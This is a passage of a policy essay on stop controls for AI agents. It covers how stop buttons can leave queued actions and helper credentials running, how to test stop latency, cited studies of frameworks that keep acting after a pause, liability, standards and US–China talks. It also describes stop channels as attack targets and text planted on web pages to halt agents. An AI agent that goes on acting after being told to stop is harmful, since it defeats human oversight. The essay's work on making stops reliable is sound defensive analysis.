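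Vendor A's button stops only the main program, which adds five more changes to the 60 already in the queue before it halts. The queue sends all 65 over the next 13 seconds, and the helper makes another 180 changes before its credential expires. In total, 245 prices change after the press, the last one six minutes later. Vendor B's button also empties the queue and revokes the helper's credential within a second, so at most six prices change.

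Tests of real software have shown the same gap. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a user interrupted a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished in all three trials.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including ones from OpenAI and Microsoft. None reliably prevented further actions after a pause, cancellation or time limit. Five could pause an agent until a person approved an action, but in all five a second action could go ahead during the pause. The frameworks also handled time limits differently. One did not allow a limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt. Another kept the user waiting past the limit while the action went through, and others reported that time had run out, but the action still finished afterward.

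Khan is a single researcher who also offers a fix. The frameworks' makers had only implied the behaviour that Khan tested for. But the basic tests use no AI model, so chance has little effect on their results. When Khan added real models, an action went ahead despite a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not occur.

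### What a shared test would have to measure

A poor product could still easily pass a test that required only a time "to the last outside effect." In the table, Vendor A's result depends on when the tester presses the button and what the agent is doing.

| Conditions of the test | Prices changed after the press | Time to the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Queue of 60, helper's credential has six minutes left | 245 | 360 s |
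| Queue of 60, helper's credential is new | 365 | 600 s |
| Queue of 60, helper's credential has ten seconds left | 70 | 13 s |
| Queue of 60, booking site learns after 20 seconds that the credential is revoked | 75 | 20 s |
| Empty queue and no helper | 5 | About 1 s |

Without changing the product, Vendor A could cut its result from six minutes to 13 seconds by pressing stop when the credential was about to expire. A shared test would therefore have to specify the number of actions per second, the length of the queue, the number of helpers and the age of their credentials, with new credentials giving the worst case.

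Revoking a credential takes time too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes contract terms for controlling agents, points out that the other party can refuse an agent only once it knows about the revocation or the credential has expired. The test should therefore measure the time from when the person presses the button to the last effect recorded by the receiving system, since the vendor's own records might show only when it sent the revocation.

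The testers would also need to define an effect. Khan counts an action as done once the agent's tool can no longer reverse it by itself, such as when it hands over an email for delivery. This definition works well for emails, but it would probably count the furniture retailer's payments as made when the payments company accepted the instruction, even though the company could still cancel them for another five minutes. A test could count such held actions separately, since they can still be stopped.

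Time alone is a poor measure of harm, because one large bank transfer in the first second could cost more than 245 wrong room prices. The test should also record the number and type of actions after the press.

A tester can never be sure that an action was the last one. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that an agent may have scheduled work for later, or that another program may start a task when the agent's regular signal stops. The test would have to outlast the longest-lived credential, and the vendor would have to list any scheduled work.

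A single successful stop is weak evidence that a system stops reliably. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports a stop test that failed once in ten runs for no known reason. If the true failure rate is one in ten, a tester who runs the test five times has a 59% chance of seeing no failure. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Such a test would take more work than pressing a button and timing it, but a standards committee seems capable of specifying one. TS 8200 already includes outside effects in the cost of control. Khan's fix is a separate program that every action must pass through. It blocked all the failures found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change, but it works only if no action can bypass it.

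### One recognisable control or many good ones

A common control helps most when somebody has to stop an agent they have never used, as when an accountant covers for a sick colleague. Even if every vendor's stop button passes its own recognition test, she may press "Approve" by mistake because it sits where the stop button is in her usual product.

Makers would give up little by adopting a shared design, since hardly anyone chooses an agent for how its stop button looks. A design requirement is also easy to check, because an inspector can see immediately whether the right symbol is there.

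The arguments for letting makers choose the form of their interfaces are that agents vary, with some having no screen, and that a committee might choose badly, as happened with the medical alarm melodies.

A shared stop symbol that had different effects on different systems would be more dangerous than different symbols. A manager used to Vendor B's agent might press stop on Vendor A's and walk away while that agent changed another 180 prices. An unfamiliar button would at least give her a reason to check.

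This last argument is a good reason to agree on the effect first, but not to leave the form open forever. Once two products stop the same things, users can rely on a shared symbol to mean the same in both. The form could also vary by kind of agent, with a symbol for agents on screens and an agreed word for agents that talk.

A functional requirement may be enough for a recruiter whose employer trains her on one system, but it is much less adequate for agents the public uses or staff who supervise products from several vendors.

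### Who pays for an unnecessary stop

A company may also hesitate to use a stop control that works. USA Today quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who points out that shutting off a data centre halts everything running there. The company could then face angry customers and claims for damages. Vermeer thinks it may not be rational for a company to stop its system if it isn't liable for the harm caused by leaving it on.

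Suppose an AI company suspects that one customer's agent is attacking outsiders. Shutting down the whole service would cost the company €2 million in refunds. If it does nothing, there is a 5% chance of €100 million in damage. The expected damage is €5 million, so the shutdown is worth it for society. But if the company would have to pay only a fifth of the damage, its own expected cost is €1 million, and it saves money by waiting. (These figures are illustrative.)

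Full liability for the damage would change the company's decision, and so would a narrower stop. If the company could suspend only the suspicious agent, at a cost of €20,000, it would have good reason to do so even with limited liability. A standard that required such a stop could therefore help without changing the law on damages.

Companies also need to know who pays if an outsider triggers a stop by mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that the parties agree in advance on how an agent's authority ends and on the legal effect of anything it did before or after that. Such a contract could settle most disputes between a hotel and its vendor, but it would not help a stranger harmed by the agent, because the stranger never signed it.

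### Competition law, patents and trade secrets

Rival companies have a fairly safe way to agree on how to build their products, though they might worry about competition law. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors normally accept a standard if anyone in the market can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and access to it is on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Under a 2004 US law, courts weigh the benefits of a standards body's work against any harm to competition. That law protects the body but not the participating companies, which still need to be careful.

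Competition law affects where AI companies cooperate on a shared interface more than whether they can. Three large companies would take a real legal risk if they designed a stop button in private and kept smaller rivals from using it, or if they used their meetings to discuss prices or launch dates. Proposing the same button to ISO would be much less risky.

Patents could complicate a standard that required a particular method of clearing queues or revoking credentials. ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, share a patent policy. It asks patent holders to license their patents free of charge or on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If a holder refuses, the committee can't include anything that depends on the patent. Even a reasonable fee could be a problem for free software, whose developers have no sales to pay it from.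 Using a plain symbol or a word such as "stop" avoids most of these problems.

Companies have reason to worry that status signals could reveal trade secrets. A screen that listed every tool and step in an agent's plan could show competitors how the agent works. But a hotel manager whose agent sets room prices mainly needs to know which prices have changed and whether more changes are coming, and the booking site already has the changed prices. A standard could require that information and leave the agent's plan private. Testers could also measure how long an agent takes to stop by monitoring the system that receives its commands, without seeing the vendor's code.

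### Who takes part in the committees

Civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to take part in standards committees, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Large technology companies, by contrast, have staff who attend for up to 80 hours a week, according to a study by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that ITU cites. That figure presumably combines the hours of several employees.

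Figures for the European committee, JTC 21, are limited. According to ETUC, 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered the committee's spring 2025 survey on inclusiveness. That is a good response rate, but ETUC warns that the answers may not represent the whole committee. The survey also left out people who couldn't afford to join.

An expert who works on a standard one day a week for three years, at 46 weeks a year, spends 138 days on it. Assuming a rate of €500 a day and six trips at €1,500 each, the total cost is roughly €78,000. That is a very small expense for a large AI company, but it could be more than a small patients' group pays an employee in a year.

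The missing groups include many of the people who would have to use the controls. An engineer from an AI company can explain how to revoke a credential but may not know how a night receptionist would react to a runaway pricing agent. The committee could give the receptionist a seat, but she would probably find most of the meetings useless. It would learn more by testing the draft control on 50 receptionists, which would take each of them only an hour.

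Outsiders also find it hard to comment early because, according to ETUC, all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality rules. Anyone who wants details of a draft has to ask their national standards body. A committee can keep its negotiations private and still publish the proposed symbols and sounds for people to try, as AAMI did with the medical alarms.

### Paying to read a standard

Standards bodies fund part of their work by selling the standards they write. For a machine manufacturer, the price is small compared with the cost of testing. It is a bigger obstacle for a volunteer who writes free agent software, especially when one standard refers to several others. The MCP and A2A specifications are free to read online, which probably helped them spread.

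The EU's Court of Justice has improved access to some standards. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit, and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, but the court annulled the refusal on 5 March 2024. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the reasons for withholding them.

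If the European oversight draft becomes a harmonised standard, a developer could rely on this ruling to request a copy. The ruling would not cover ISO/IEC guidance that has no such role in EU law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards, so a developer who obtains one may not be allowed to republish it.

If standards were free to read, the bodies that publish them would have to replace the lost sales revenue. Higher fees for taking part would make the committees even less open to small groups. Public funding would be better, at least for standards that companies use to comply with the law.

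### Trade rules and national approaches

World trade law already favours international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim such as safety. A regulation that has such an aim and follows an international standard is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily.

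The agreement can't do much for stop controls on AI agents yet, because there is no international standard for a common control. It also covers only goods, and a hotel that uses an agent over the internet may be buying a service. The rules for services are weaker on standards. The agreement also asks governments to regulate performance instead of design wherever appropriate, so a country that required a particular button might have to justify it.

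Governments also differ on who should write standards. EU law sets the goal, and the Commission asks the European standards bodies to work out the details. In the United States, a 1995 law directs federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical. China's government issues national standards itself and can make them mandatory, as it plans to do for automated driving.

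Countries don't even agree on what makes a standard international. EU law recognises ISO, IEC and ITU. The United States also accepts standards from private bodies that work openly and by consensus, which could include SAE International, where the turquoise lamp for automated driving originated. A stop-control standard from an American body might therefore count as international in the United States but not in the EU.

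The three international bodies have tried to coordinate their work on AI. In the Seoul Statement of 2 December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU committed themselves to:

- consider social as well as technical questions in their standards
- improve their understanding of how standards affect human rights
- build a more inclusive community of people who develop and use standards
- work with governments and companies to help others build expertise in AI.

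The third commitment could put more users on the committees. None of the four deals with stop controls or status signals.

National rivalry makes it harder to win support for a common stop control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Derek Bambauer, a law professor quoted by USA Today, warns that an American kill-switch law could make AI from other countries more attractive. Foreign customers already had reason to worry after the US order in June led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

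Those fears are reasonable when a foreign government can use the switch, but they hardly apply to a button that a hotel manager uses on her own AI agent. Countries could agree on the button and what it does while each keeps its own power to order shutdowns.

### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

The US–China dialogue on AI shows that two rivals can make progress without agreeing on any details. The two governments held their first session in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the summit in Washington that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

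The American and Chinese announcements used different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, and the Chinese State Council on "AI incidents". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China said it respected the American wording, but China did not clearly adopt it. This difference is mostly symbolic, and the lack of a definition of an incident matters more. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents the channel would cover or what information the countries would share.

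Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the US and Chinese governments first need rules that make AI companies report serious incidents at home, and would then have to agree on when to alert each other. He suggests an agent breaking into websites in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a website without doing much damage would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's.

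Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

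No written statement from the talks included the understanding, VOA reports. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from China's state news agency, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). It is also unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place.

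By the start of December, the countries had agreed to talk and to set up a channel, but had announced no common test, stop control or status signal. Even a modest incident channel would need shared definitions of terms such as "stopped" and "under control". Technical staff could work on those definitions without either country giving up any lead in AI.

### A shared stop channel is a shared target

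Security engineers have a different reason to be wary of a common stop command. If one message could halt any company's agents, an attacker who learned to send it could stop payroll, hotel bookings and hospital rotas at the same time. If each company used a different system, the attacker would have to break into each one separately.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tests text meant to halt malicious web agents that read it. A text that halted every agent would get a perfect score for stopping harmful ones but would also work as an attack on legitimate ones, so the benchmark also measures whether agents can still complete 250 harmless tasks. A shared test of stop controls needs a similar check, or vendors could pass by making their agents stop too easily.

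Requiring a login would block many false stops but slow down genuine ones. During a 20-second login at the hotel, the main program and its helper would make another 110 price changes. Without the login, anybody who walked past the reception desk could halt the agent.

AI agents from different companies could share a stop symbol and message while each company kept its own list of people and programs allowed to use them. A stolen key would then expose only one company. Cash machines likewise have similar keypads, but each customer has a separate PIN, so a thief who learns one can't empty every account.

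The hotel could also let any member of staff pause the agent for five minutes without logging in. The agent would then resume unless a manager had logged in and confirmed the stop. A prank would leave the hotel with outdated prices for five minutes, which is usually better than six minutes of wrong ones. The software would have to limit repeated pauses, or someone could keep the agent offline all day. For an agent that runs hospital equipment, even a short pause might be too dangerous.

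Designers also have to decide what an agent does when it loses contact with the stop channel. An attacker who cuts the connection can halt an agent designed to stop, or prevent anyone from stopping one designed to carry on. A hotel's pricing agent should probably stop, because the hotel can manage with yesterday's prices. For a service that has to continue, *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. The replacement should not depend on the same channel, or one attack could disable both.
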